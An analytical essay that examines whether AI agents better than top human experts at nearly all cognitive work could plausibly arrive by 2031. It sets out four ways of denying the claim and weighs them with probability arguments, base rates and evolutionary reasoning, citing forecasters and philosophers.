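# Whether smarter-than-human AI agents could arrive soon, and which ways of denying it can be defended

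## What is claimed, and the four ways of denying it

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and using tools without a person directing each step. Some researchers and forecasters hold that agents better than top human experts at nearly all cognitive work could plausibly arrive within a few years. "Cognitive work" means roughly what a person could do remotely through a computer, which includes tax law but not plumbing. Others reject this claim on different grounds. Some think no machine could do it, some think today's technology won't lead to it, some expect it to take decades, and some expect such agents to matter much less than enthusiasts suppose.

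### From predicting text to acting

The leading agents run on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. A neural network is a large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, software cuts a very large body of text into short pieces, and for each position the network assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the connection strengths slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next, and repeats this over an immense number of examples.

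Developers score the result by its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that followed. Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely candidates. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence this one process produces.

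A freshly pretrained model only continues text. To make it useful, developers train it further, partly on worked examples and partly by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). The reward can come from people's preferences between answers or, for tasks such as proofs and programs with tests, from an automatic check. An automatic check can take a model beyond imitation, because a method that works earns the reward even if no example contained it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from this later training and from letting models use more computation on intermediate steps before they answer. Earlier gains had come largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

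The model only produces text, but ordinary software, known as scaffolding, turns it into an agent. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes an action, such as a command to run a program's tests. The software executes the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next action. This loop can run for minutes or days.

Any description of what agents can do dates quickly. In December 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, notes that this was above an already exponential trend. The best agents of December 2026 are well past that level. They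 write and test programs, operate other software, and do some of the work of AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports METR's recent estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and METR's guess that help from AI accounts for perhaps four-fifths of the acceleration. Agents' abilities have also been very uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found, from evidence up to late 2025, that systems excelled on difficult tests but failed at some basic tasks or had trouble with an unfamiliar interface.

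### Four milestones, and how people talk past each other

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the most familiar milestone and the vaguest. It means AI at about human level across most cognitive tasks, but the companies building it disagree on the details. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares their definitions. OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, Google as being at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft as matching human performance at all tasks. None of them specifies which humans they mean, for example the best at each task or an average over everybody.

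Financial interests also influence how people define AGI. Leaked documents showed that Microsoft and OpenAI had tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, because Microsoft's rights were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Fletcher and Khan point out that such a threshold can reward delay and vagueness about what the systems can do. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, by contrast, Elon Musk asserted that GPT-4, a model from 2023, already amounted to a form of AGI.

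The later milestones are defined more precisely. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. A smarter-than-human agent, the milestone the claim is about, matches or exceeds top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills. The AI Futures Project calls this top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

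Forecasters usually expect the milestones in roughly this order, with SAR quickly leading to the rest through recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems). But the order might not hold, because a system could take over AI research and still not meet someone's criteria for AGI.

Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. They observe that both may be right, because the computer scientist is predicting when the first AGI system will exist, probably inside the company that built it, and the economist is predicting when the economy will measurably change. Deployment comes between the two, as firms build the technology into products and routines.

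Forecasts can vary with the wording of the question, even within one group of people. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. People can also use the same word for different things. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses "superintelligence" for systems that include SAR and TED-AI, which the AI Futures Project counts as earlier milestones. Two people who both predict "superintelligence in 2027" may therefore be predicting different things.

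### Plausible, probable, certain

The claim is that smarter-than-human AI agents are plausibly imminent. "Imminent" means within about five years, by the end of 2031. "Plausibly" means that the probability is too high to set aside, with 10% as the working threshold. Someone who puts the probability at 15% or 70% therefore accepts the claim, while someone who puts it at 1% denies it.

This makes the claim weaker than it sounds, and easier to accept by accident. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a fifty-fifty chance by the end of some year T years after 2026, and thinks the chance is the same in each year for as long as the thing has not happened. The probability by the end of 2031 is then

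P = 1 − 2^(−5/T).

For a median date of 2045, T is 19 and P is about 17%. On these assumptions, someone who says "probably not before 2045" has accepted the claim. P falls below one in ten only if the median is around 2059 or later. These figures depend on assuming a steady yearly chance. A forecaster who thinks several discoveries must come one after another will put less probability on the early years, and one who thinks the present burst of investment is the best shot for a long time will put more. But someone who says "I expect it later" has not denied the claim unless they also say how unlikely "soon" is.

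Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance, but he also worries that people have begun to treat it as the baseline scenario.

The one-in-ten threshold is a convention, and someone who puts the probability at 5% counts as a denier but can hardly ignore the possibility. Sarma and colleagues argue that planners should work from scenarios that are plausible, consequential and require preparation, as defence ministries plan for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. On that view, a low probability doesn't settle whether to prepare.

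### The denials

People who reject the claim, or wave it away, say one of four things.

1. Never. No machine could match top human experts across cognitive work, whatever its design.
2. Not by this route. Machines might do it, but language models, and the agents developers build on them, cannot lead there.
3. Not soon. The route may be sound, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2031 is too small to take seriously.
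4. Not with large effects. Agents of this kind may arrive on time and still change far less than people expect.

"Never" is the most ambitious of the four denials, because it covers every date and every design. It also commits anyone who makes it to a definition of AGI. Fletcher and Khan, who are critical of talk about AGI, remark that dismissing AGI outright assumes there is some specific thing to dismiss.

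"Not by this route" often rests on the idea that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which recombines patterns from its training data without understanding them and so is bound to fail on truly new problems. This denial alone implies nothing about dates, because someone could think language models are a dead end and still expect something better in 2029.

"Not soon" relies least on philosophy. Someone who holds this view can accept every claim about what machines could do in principle and point to things that might stop current progress. Sarma and colleagues list a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation as possible causes of another "AI winter", the field's name for its past slumps.

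Of the four denials, only "not with large effects" is compatible with the claim. Someone who holds it can agree that smarter-than-human agents will exist in 2030 but deny that they will have large effects, for instance because factories, laws and habits change slowly.

A popular candidate for a fifth denial is that current systems lack something essential, such as lasting memory. This belongs under "not by this route" if no further development of language models could supply what is missing, and under "not soon" if supplying it would just take time. People often don't say which they mean, though it makes a large difference to what evidence would count against them. Each denial has to reject a different premise of the claim.

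Whether smarter-than-human agents could arrive soon is a separate question from whether they would have experiences, be dangerous or be desirable. Every milestone above concerns what a system can do, so none depends on whether it has experiences. According to Sarma and colleagues, systems short of AGI could already pose serious risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while a system could excel across many cognitive domains without the independent pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers. People can also think such systems may arrive soon without wanting them to. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028, and in the same post they call it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development.

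### Whether it is already here

Some people think the argument about dates is over because AGI is already here. In a 2026 comment in the journal *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued that current language models already constitute AGI. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they say that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking, or superiority to humans. No individual person has the first two. They then consider three tiers of evidence, of the kind people accept from one another. The first is conversation at the level of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text alone. In one such test in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second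 is expert performance, which includes olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The third is revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any human makes. Chen and his colleagues hold that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is as much as we ask of each other.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite verdict a few months earlier in *A Definition of AGI*. They count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests, which gives ten domains worth ten points each. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. GPT-5's scores varied widely by domain. It got full marks in mathematics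 and in reading and writing, seven points for reasoning on the spot, and zero for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a test requiring parity in every domain cannot certify a system with such a gap, however high it scores elsewhere.

The two camps hardly differ on the facts. Both would grant that the models of 2025 solved olympiad problems, and the San Diego authors could also grant the memory gap and reply that a human with amnesia remains generally intelligent. They disagree about whether general intelligence means enough breadth and depth or the full set of human abilities. One can also object that the comparison is lopsided, because the concept of intelligence comes from human minds, whereas people built language models to predict text. That difference may well bear on what we should call intelligent, but much less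 on what the models can do.

Neither verdict does much to settle the claim about smarter-than-human agents. If Chen and his colleagues are right, AGI has arrived but top-expert performance at virtually everything has not, which is why their third tier stays empty. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, even a system that scored 100 would only match one educated adult, since they deliberately exclude the pooled skills of all experts, and they make no prediction about automation. A low score would not rule out expert work either. Their tests try to isolate the underlying ability so that a system cannot pass by using compensatory strategies, but an employer does not care whether an agent remembers last month's meeting or looks it up in a file. Hendrycks and colleagues fairly complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as systems master tasks, so it is sensible not to let any important conclusion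 depend on the term.

### Whether intelligence is the sort of thing one can exceed

A more radical objection is that the claim is meaningless. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made it in 2017, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argues that intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, and that it no more forms a single ladder than evolution does. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can do, yet nobody thinks squirrels are smarter than people. Pocket calculators are better than us at arithmetic. If there is no single quantity, then "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Kelly also argues that every engineering design trades one strength against another, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised machine. After two centuries of industry, no single machine outperforms an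 average person at every physical task that person can do.

Psychologists have a partial reply, because people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Since 1904 they have summarised this pattern with a general factor, *g*, which typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores between people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the variation. When he split the models by period, using four benchmarks, the share was 92% for 2023 to early 2024 and dropped to 64% once models specialised for reasoning appeared.

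Krakauer himself says that the four models in the last period are too few to confirm a second factor, so the drop doesn't show that general ability is splitting into separate abilities, which would have helped Kelly's case. The high correlations are also suspect, because later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, and this alone raises all the correlations.

A more basic reason not to rely on *g* as evidence in either direction is that correlations measure how models differ from one another, not how high they score. Adding twenty points to every model's score on every test would leave every correlation unchanged. AI could therefore outscore the best humans on every test while its general factor disappeared, or show a perfect general factor while doing very badly on all of them.

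What the claim needs is a list. Write a(t) for how well an agent does task t, and h(t) for how well the best human experts at that task do it. The claim is then that, by the end of 2031, there may plausibly be an agent for which a(t) ≥ h(t) for virtually every t on the list of cognitive tasks. Nobody has to add the scores up or rank squirrels. The list would include such things as:

- turning a loosely worded request into a large working program, and maintaining it for a year;
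- finding the gap in a proof and repairing it;
- taking a scientific question through to a design for the experiments and an analysis of the results;
- drafting a contract in a field of law that changed last month;
- joining an unfamiliar organisation, learning how it works, and running a project there in which the goals conflict.

The last item reflects Fletcher and Khan's good point that benchmarks mostly reward performance on well-specified problems, while human ability shows most clearly when the problem is badly specified and the norms are ambiguous. A list of exam questions would make the claim far too easy to satisfy.

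Restated this way, the objection in The Technium is a prediction rather than a claim about meaning: no single system will ever outperform us at everything we do. That might be right, but the argument from trade-offs is weaker than it looks, because an agent need not be a single all-purpose mechanism. It can use a calculator for arithmetic, a search engine for facts and a specialised model for the shape of a protein, and the definition covers what the agent and its tools achieve together.

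The word "virtually" deserves more suspicion. A few exceptions would hardly matter if they were things like judging rhythm or naming a tune, but an inability to learn on the job would matter much more, because most of the tasks on the list involve such learning.

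## The argument premise by premise, and what a denial has to show

The case for smarter-than-human agents by the end of 2031 rests on four premises.

1. It is physically possible for a machine to be as intelligent as a human.
2. Current methods, extended in ways already under way, keep adding the abilities that matter.
3. The inputs to progress (chiefly compute, data, power and money) will keep growing for some years.
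4. The gap that remains is small relative to the rate of progress.

If all four premises are true, such agents will arrive within about five years. The claim is only that this is plausible, so a person can accept it and still have some doubts about each premise.

The premises about methods and inputs concern how fast AI improves, and the premise about the gap compares that speed with the distance left. If g is the remaining gap and r is a year's progress, closing the gap takes g/r years, and the premise amounts to g/r ≤ 5. This ratio can't be calculated exactly, because nobody has a unit for g that covers all cognitive work. The usual substitute is the length of the tasks agents can finish, which is a better measure for programming than for running a project with conflicting goals. The rate r can also change. If AI takes over part of the research, r grows as g shrinks, and a gap that would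 take eight years to close at today's pace might take four.

People who say "never" reject the premise about physical possibility, and those who say "not by this route" reject the premise about methods. Those who say "not soon" can reject either of the other two premises, by arguing that the inputs might run short or that the gap might be much wider than it looks. Saying "not with large effects" doesn't require rejecting any of the four premises.

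### An older argument and its escape clause

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) makes a similar argument, familiar to philosophers, in three steps. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human before long. Soon after, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

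Every step carries the qualification "absent defeaters". For Chalmers, a defeater is something that prevents intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a decision to stop. If people prove unable to build such systems, that is not a defeater, and Chalmers is wrong. He admits that the line is blurry for cases such as a shortage of resources. His definition is narrower than the reading given by the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci in a critical account for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Pigliucci took the phrase to mean "absent anything that may get in the way", which would make the argument nearly empty.

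The claim about 2031 has no such clause. A war that cut off the supply of chips, or a treaty against large training runs, would not refute Chalmers's argument but would count fully against arrival by 2031. Anyone who gives a probability for 2031 has to allow for such events, and a sceptic may appeal to them. But the claim about 2031 needs only Chalmers's first two steps, because it doesn't say there will be minds as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a mouse's.

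This section sets the argument out in premises for the same reason Chalmers did, to show exactly what an opponent has to deny and what else they must accept if they deny it.

### What the multiplication shows

Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives physical possibility a probability of 0.95. They then give 0.6 to the premise about methods, 0.7 to the one about inputs and 0.5 to the one about the gap, each time assuming that the earlier premises are true. The probability that all four hold is

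0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.2.

This person thinks current methods are only somewhat more likely than not to be enough, and treats the size of the gap as a 50-50 question. Their estimate still comes to one in five, twice the one-in-ten threshold.

To get from 20% to 1% by changing a single number, they would have to divide it by twenty, for instance by giving the premise about the gap 2.5% instead of 50%. They could also spread the doubt across several premises, but with physical possibility at 0.95, the other three numbers would have to multiply to about 0.0105, so at least one of them would have to be below 0.22. Anyone who calls the chance of early arrival negligible must therefore think that some premise is probably false, and ought to be able to say which.

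A milder denial doesn't require a strong opinion about any of the last three premises. Giving them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 brings the total to 9.5%, just under the threshold.

People can easily get this multiplication wrong, most often because they estimate each premise separately even though the premises tend to be true or false together. If the methods keep working, investors keep paying, and both make the gap more likely to close. Suppose there is an even chance that the field is in good shape, in which case the last three premises have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and an even chance that it is in bad shape, in which case they have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The averages are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, as before. But the chance that all three hold is 0.648 in the good case and 0.03 in the bad one, which averages 0.339. With physical possibility at 0.95, the total is 32%,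 compared with the 20% that comes from multiplying the averages.

The product also leaves out other routes to smarter-than-human agents. If a different design has a 5% chance of succeeding in the cases where the main argument fails, 20% becomes 24%. Current methods might also reach that level unevenly, with some abilities improving before others. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, an online debate, discusses an argument from the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* that language models need steady progress only in the abilities that speed up AI research, because the others can catch up later. If that is right, showing that some ability lags does not by itself refute the premise about methods.

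There are also errors that make the product too high. No list of premises is complete, and leaving one out has this effect. Splitting the argument into more steps tends to make the product too low, since five steps that each seem safe at 90% multiply to 59%. The product is a poor forecast, but it is useful for finding where two people disagree.

### Seventy years of failure

Statisticians use the word "prior" for how likely a person thinks something is before looking at the details. Many people have a tiny prior for machines that outdo experts at everything. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) gives the general principle that crazy things rarely happen and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.

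In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky tries to explain why some predictions feel too wild to believe. He suggests that there is usually a simple way of looking at the matter that makes the prediction seem very unlikely. When a founder says their start-up will be the next Google, we think of all the other start-ups. With AI, we think of the field's record. Researchers have been trying to build machines with human-level intelligence since a workshop at Dartmouth in 1956, and they have not yet built one that matches top experts in every field.

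A standard way to work out what such a record implies comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance p of a sunrise, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any observations. Each sunrise then shifts belief towards higher values of p. Davidson (2021) applies this rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, counting each year since 1956 as a trial. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost, which is close to a smarter-than-human agent with a price limit.

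After n failures in a row, Laplace's rule gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next trial fails too. With 70 failures behind us, the chance of five more is

71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 × 74/75 × 75/76 = 71/76,

so the chance of success within five years is 5/76, or about 7%. That is not far below the threshold, although the only evidence that went into it is failure.

A sceptic should not accept this figure, and Davidson doesn't. If every value of p is equally likely, the chance of success is 50% in the first year and 91% within the first ten years. Nobody who knew how ambitious research projects go would have given those odds in 1956. The results also depend on the arbitrary choice of one-year trials. The chance for the first decade drops to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

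Davidson's remedy is to choose the first-year chance by looking at comparable efforts. One comparison is with ambitious goals in science and technology, where he lists 11 examples with a median time to success of 75 years. He chooses a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate, and says his arguments for these numbers are fairly weak. If the first-year chance is 1/N, the chance of success within the next k years, after n years of failure, is k/(N + n + k − 1). For n = 70 and k = 5, this gives the following.

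| Chance of success in the first year | Yearly chance after 70 failures | Chance within the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 2.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 1.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 0.5% |

On the central estimate, 70 years of failure lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Someone who expected from the start that AGI would take centuries has learned very little from not seeing it yet, so the appeal to 70 years of failure rests almost entirely on how hard the problem looked in 1956.

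Davidson also tried counting each given percentage increase in total research effort, or in the compute used for the largest systems, as a trial, since calendar years may be the wrong unit. Because both have been growing fast, a recent year contains many more trials than a year in the 1970s. His central estimate of the probability that AGI arrives by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% for research effort and 15% for compute. After averaging over the versions and giving some weight to AGI being impossible, he arrived at 8%. Other choices he found reasonable gave results from 1% to 18%.

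One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, which explains the model, called the model useless because research is not a series of trials with a meaningful first one. Davidson answers that the trials don't have to be real, since they are just a way of spreading belief over how much effort the goal will take. He also tried models in which several steps have to succeed in order. Their yearly chances started much lower but came within a factor of two of the simple model's after a few decades, because they don't assume that any particular number of steps remains.

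The bigger limitation, which Davidson also points out, is that the model leaves out how good AI systems are. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. As of late 2026, much of the omitted evidence suggests the figures are too low.

Bayes' rule gives the strength that evidence must have. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if such agents arrive by 2031 than if they do not. A prior of 1.3% means odds of about 1 to 74, and a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so moving from the first to the second takes a ratio of about 8. Starting from 0.5%, it takes about 24, and starting from Laplace's figure, less than 2. Moving from 1.3% to even odds takes a ratio of 74. Fairly ordinary evidence is therefore enough to call the arrival of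 such agents "plausible", but calling it "probable" requires much stronger evidence.

But it does need some evidence. *Thoughts on short timelines* warns against saying 10% just because one has no idea. The same reasoning would give 10% each to advanced nanotechnology, a nuclear catastrophe and a complete breakdown of the financial system within ten years. With twenty independent events of this kind, the chance of at least one happening in a decade would be 88%, but in most decades none does.

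Karnofsky takes another prior more seriously, which is that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries. He says this makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036. His main reply is that growth had been speeding up over the much longer run. But this prior bears on how much the world will change, not on when a capable agent first exists.

### Who has to prove what

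Helen Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, argues that the burden of proof now falls on people who dismiss human-level AI within a couple of decades as science fiction. Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, recalls that it used to take strong evidence to suggest that human-level AI might arrive in the first half of this century. One 2016 post took 8,500 words to defend a chance of more than 10% by 2036. "Short timelines" then meant ten or twenty years, and people with long timelines saw no sign of anything within thirty. By 2025, many well-known sceptics were saying ten or twenty years.

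A reader commenting on Toner's essay objected that the burden of proof still falls on those who expect fast progress, and cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers did not believe that current approaches would achieve AGI. That is a reason to doubt the premise about methods, but no arrival date follows from it. Toner's argument concerns decades, so someone who expects human-level AI in 2042 can accept the consensus she describes and still deny that such AI could arrive by 2031.

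It may be a mistake to place the burden of proof on one side. The idea comes from the courts, where somebody has to lose if nobody proves anything. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court. A court throws out rumours about the defendant even when they are decent evidence, and science is similarly strict about what it admits. This makes science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, roughly eighty years before there was anything like a consensus. Cotra thinks the strictness is worth having because it lets people with very different priors agree in the end. By those standards, a scientist may well decline to assert that smarter-than-human agents could arrive by 2031. But that is different from asserting that they won't, and someone who puts the chance at 1% needs reasons just as much as someone who puts it at 50%.

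In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives about a one-in-five chance that within five years there will be AI that doubles the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if it were misaligned. He compares officials who pick whichever date suits them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as usual because the experts also find it credible that nothing will happen. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a much weaker claim, that reasonable people should give superintelligence at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years, though an estimate of 1% would still count as a denial.

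### Responsible scepticism

Williams favours what he calls "responsible" scepticism about the superintelligence perspective, his name for a set of three predictions. The first is that AI will probably automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years. The second is that this will quickly lead to systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will radically transform the world very shortly after they arrive.

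Responsible sceptics doubt the package but acknowledge what AI can do. They don't call current systems stochastic parrots or deny abilities that AI already has. They don't confidently predict that progress in deep learning (the training of large neural networks) is about to stall, or assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could have. Williams counts Steven Pinker and Arvind Narayanan among such sceptics.

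He broadly shares this position, but much of his essay is about its limits. He knows of no conclusive argument for it, so sceptics must allow that the "crazy AI people", as he affectionately calls them, might be right, and he thinks this should count heavily in collective decisions. He thinks the best sceptical arguments are about speed and scale. They may show that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and change more gradual than enthusiasts expect, but they aren't arguments against the direction of change.

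The package is much stronger than the claim about 2031, so a good deal of responsible scepticism about the package does not deny that claim. It becomes a denial only if doubts about speed push the probability below one in ten. Several independent arguments of moderate strength can justify a probability that low even if none is decisive, but without a decisive argument, near-certainty is hard to defend.

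### Five tests for a denial

These considerations suggest five tests of the argument for a denial. A denial whose argument fails them could still turn out to be true.

1. *It attacks the claim actually made.* Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development down. One could demolish that forecast and leave the claim about 2031 standing. In September 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, declared that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. Taken by itself, that statement concerns two companies and a higher milestone, so it could be true even if some company had smarter-than-human agents by 2031. Asya Bergal put the question properly in a 2020 talk, when she asked whether the chance of human-level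 AI within 20 years was less than 5%. That names a milestone, a period and a probability.

2. *It fits what AI systems already do.* In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A theory on which language models can only repeat what they have read has to explain that. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Three AI Pills*, complains about people who judge AI by memories of an old chatbot or by studies that were out of date before they appeared. The test applies to enthusiasts as well, who have to account for the simple things that agents still get wrong.

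3. *It names a mechanism.* A low prior is a respectable place to start, but on Davidson's central estimate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 is enough to overcome it. A denier therefore needs a reason why progress so far is weaker evidence than it looks, or why it will stop. Perhaps the electricity will run out, or some necessary ability will not come from any amount of the present kind of training. It is not enough to say that there must be a limit somewhere. Mowshowitz notes how often people confuse "there is some upper bound" with being at or near it, and a denier has to give a reason for thinking that the limit comes before expert level.

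4. *It would not have ruled out what has since happened.* Helen Toner, in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, recalls that in 2022 headlines about deep learning hitting a wall appeared very close to the launch of ChatGPT. A simple check is to imagine someone making the same argument in 2020 and ask what it would have told them to expect. "They have been trying since 1956 and it has never worked" would have counted just as heavily against a computer that could hold a conversation about anything. A denier can still use an argument with a bad record, but has to explain what is different this time.

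5. *It says what would refute it.* Mowshowitz thinks it is wrong to expect AI to become very powerful yet stop short of superintelligence, but he calls the position reasonable in someone who knows their cruxes, the points on which their view depends. Sarma and colleagues suggest two observations that should make people revise the assumptions behind longer timelines: agents that complete multiweek software projects on their own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. A denier is free to reject these and propose others. Someone who can't name any could go on holding the same view until the day such an agent arrived.

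## Whether machines could ever match human intelligence

The best evidence that a machine could match human intelligence is the human brain, a physical object that weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on roughly 20 watts and, as far as anyone can tell, obeys the same physical laws as everything else. So some arrangements of matter can do expert cognitive work, and the open question is whether people could ever build another one out of different materials.

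In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) explains that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any discrete-state machine, meaning one that jumps from one definite state to another. A brain's voltages and chemical concentrations vary smoothly instead, but a computer can track them as finely as its storage allows, and neurons are so noisy that a brain could hardly work if it relied on the hundredth decimal place. Anyone who says machines could never match human intelligence therefore has to find something in the brain that affects performance and that no computation can imitate, or explain why people could never find the right computation.

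### Evolution and the objection from luck

Evolution produced a working design even though it had no foresight and wasn't aiming at intelligence, which seems to answer the worry that we couldn't find the right computation. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the evolution of intelligence to that of flight, which birds, bats and insects achieved long before people did. Chalmers similarly argued that if evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, we can probably produce it too.

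Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, discuss the objection that our own existence may not be evidence of how hard it was for evolution to find intelligence. Suppose workable designs are so rare that evolution finds one on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life. The few civilisations that exist would still observe that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved nearly everywhere.

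Whether it does depends on an unsettled dispute, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. One school tells you to reason as if you were randomly drawn from everyone who exists. Everyone in the heads world is in one of those rooms, but only 1% of people in the tails world are, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The other school adds that your existence favours worlds with more people. This makes tails a hundred times more likely before you see your room number, so seeing it brings the probability of heads back to 1/2. If you start with even odds on whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, the second school's rule makes it 10^1000 times more likely that it is easy. Shulman and Bostrom grant that people may object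 to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence.

On the first school's view, we need evidence that observers wouldn't be guaranteed to find on their own planet. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses developed memory and tool use separately from us, as did crows and elephants on other branches. We could have existed without any of this, so it is some evidence that these abilities aren't extremely hard to evolve. But the wormlike ancestor already had a nervous system, which might itself have been an extraordinary fluke, and no other lineage that we know of reached human-level intelligence independently. The paper concludes, in a passage Sarma and colleagues quote, that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument".

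Since 2012, neural networks trained on text have learned to write working programs. This is evidence of the same kind as the existence of brains, but it is stronger because every civilisation must find brains in its past, whereas it could exist without ever seeing a network do this. If useful designs were as rare as in the 1-in-10^1000 scenario, a few decades of searching should have found nothing like this. The evidence isn't decisive, because language models had human text to learn from and the remaining steps to human-level intelligence could still be very hard.

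The evolutionary argument doesn't supply a method either. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 calculations per second, when the largest supercomputer of the time could perform 10^16. Engineers could skip much of what evolution produced, such as immune systems, but no one knows whether that would reduce the computation required by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

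All this concerns how hard the search is. A brain that arose by a one-in-10^1000 fluke would still be a working brain, so the selection effect doesn't weaken the premise about physical possibility.

### The objections of 1950

Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with whether a computer could pass what people now call the Turing test. He expected that in about fifty years, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the computer from a human after five minutes. It took longer than he expected, but GPT-4.5 easily met that standard in 2025.

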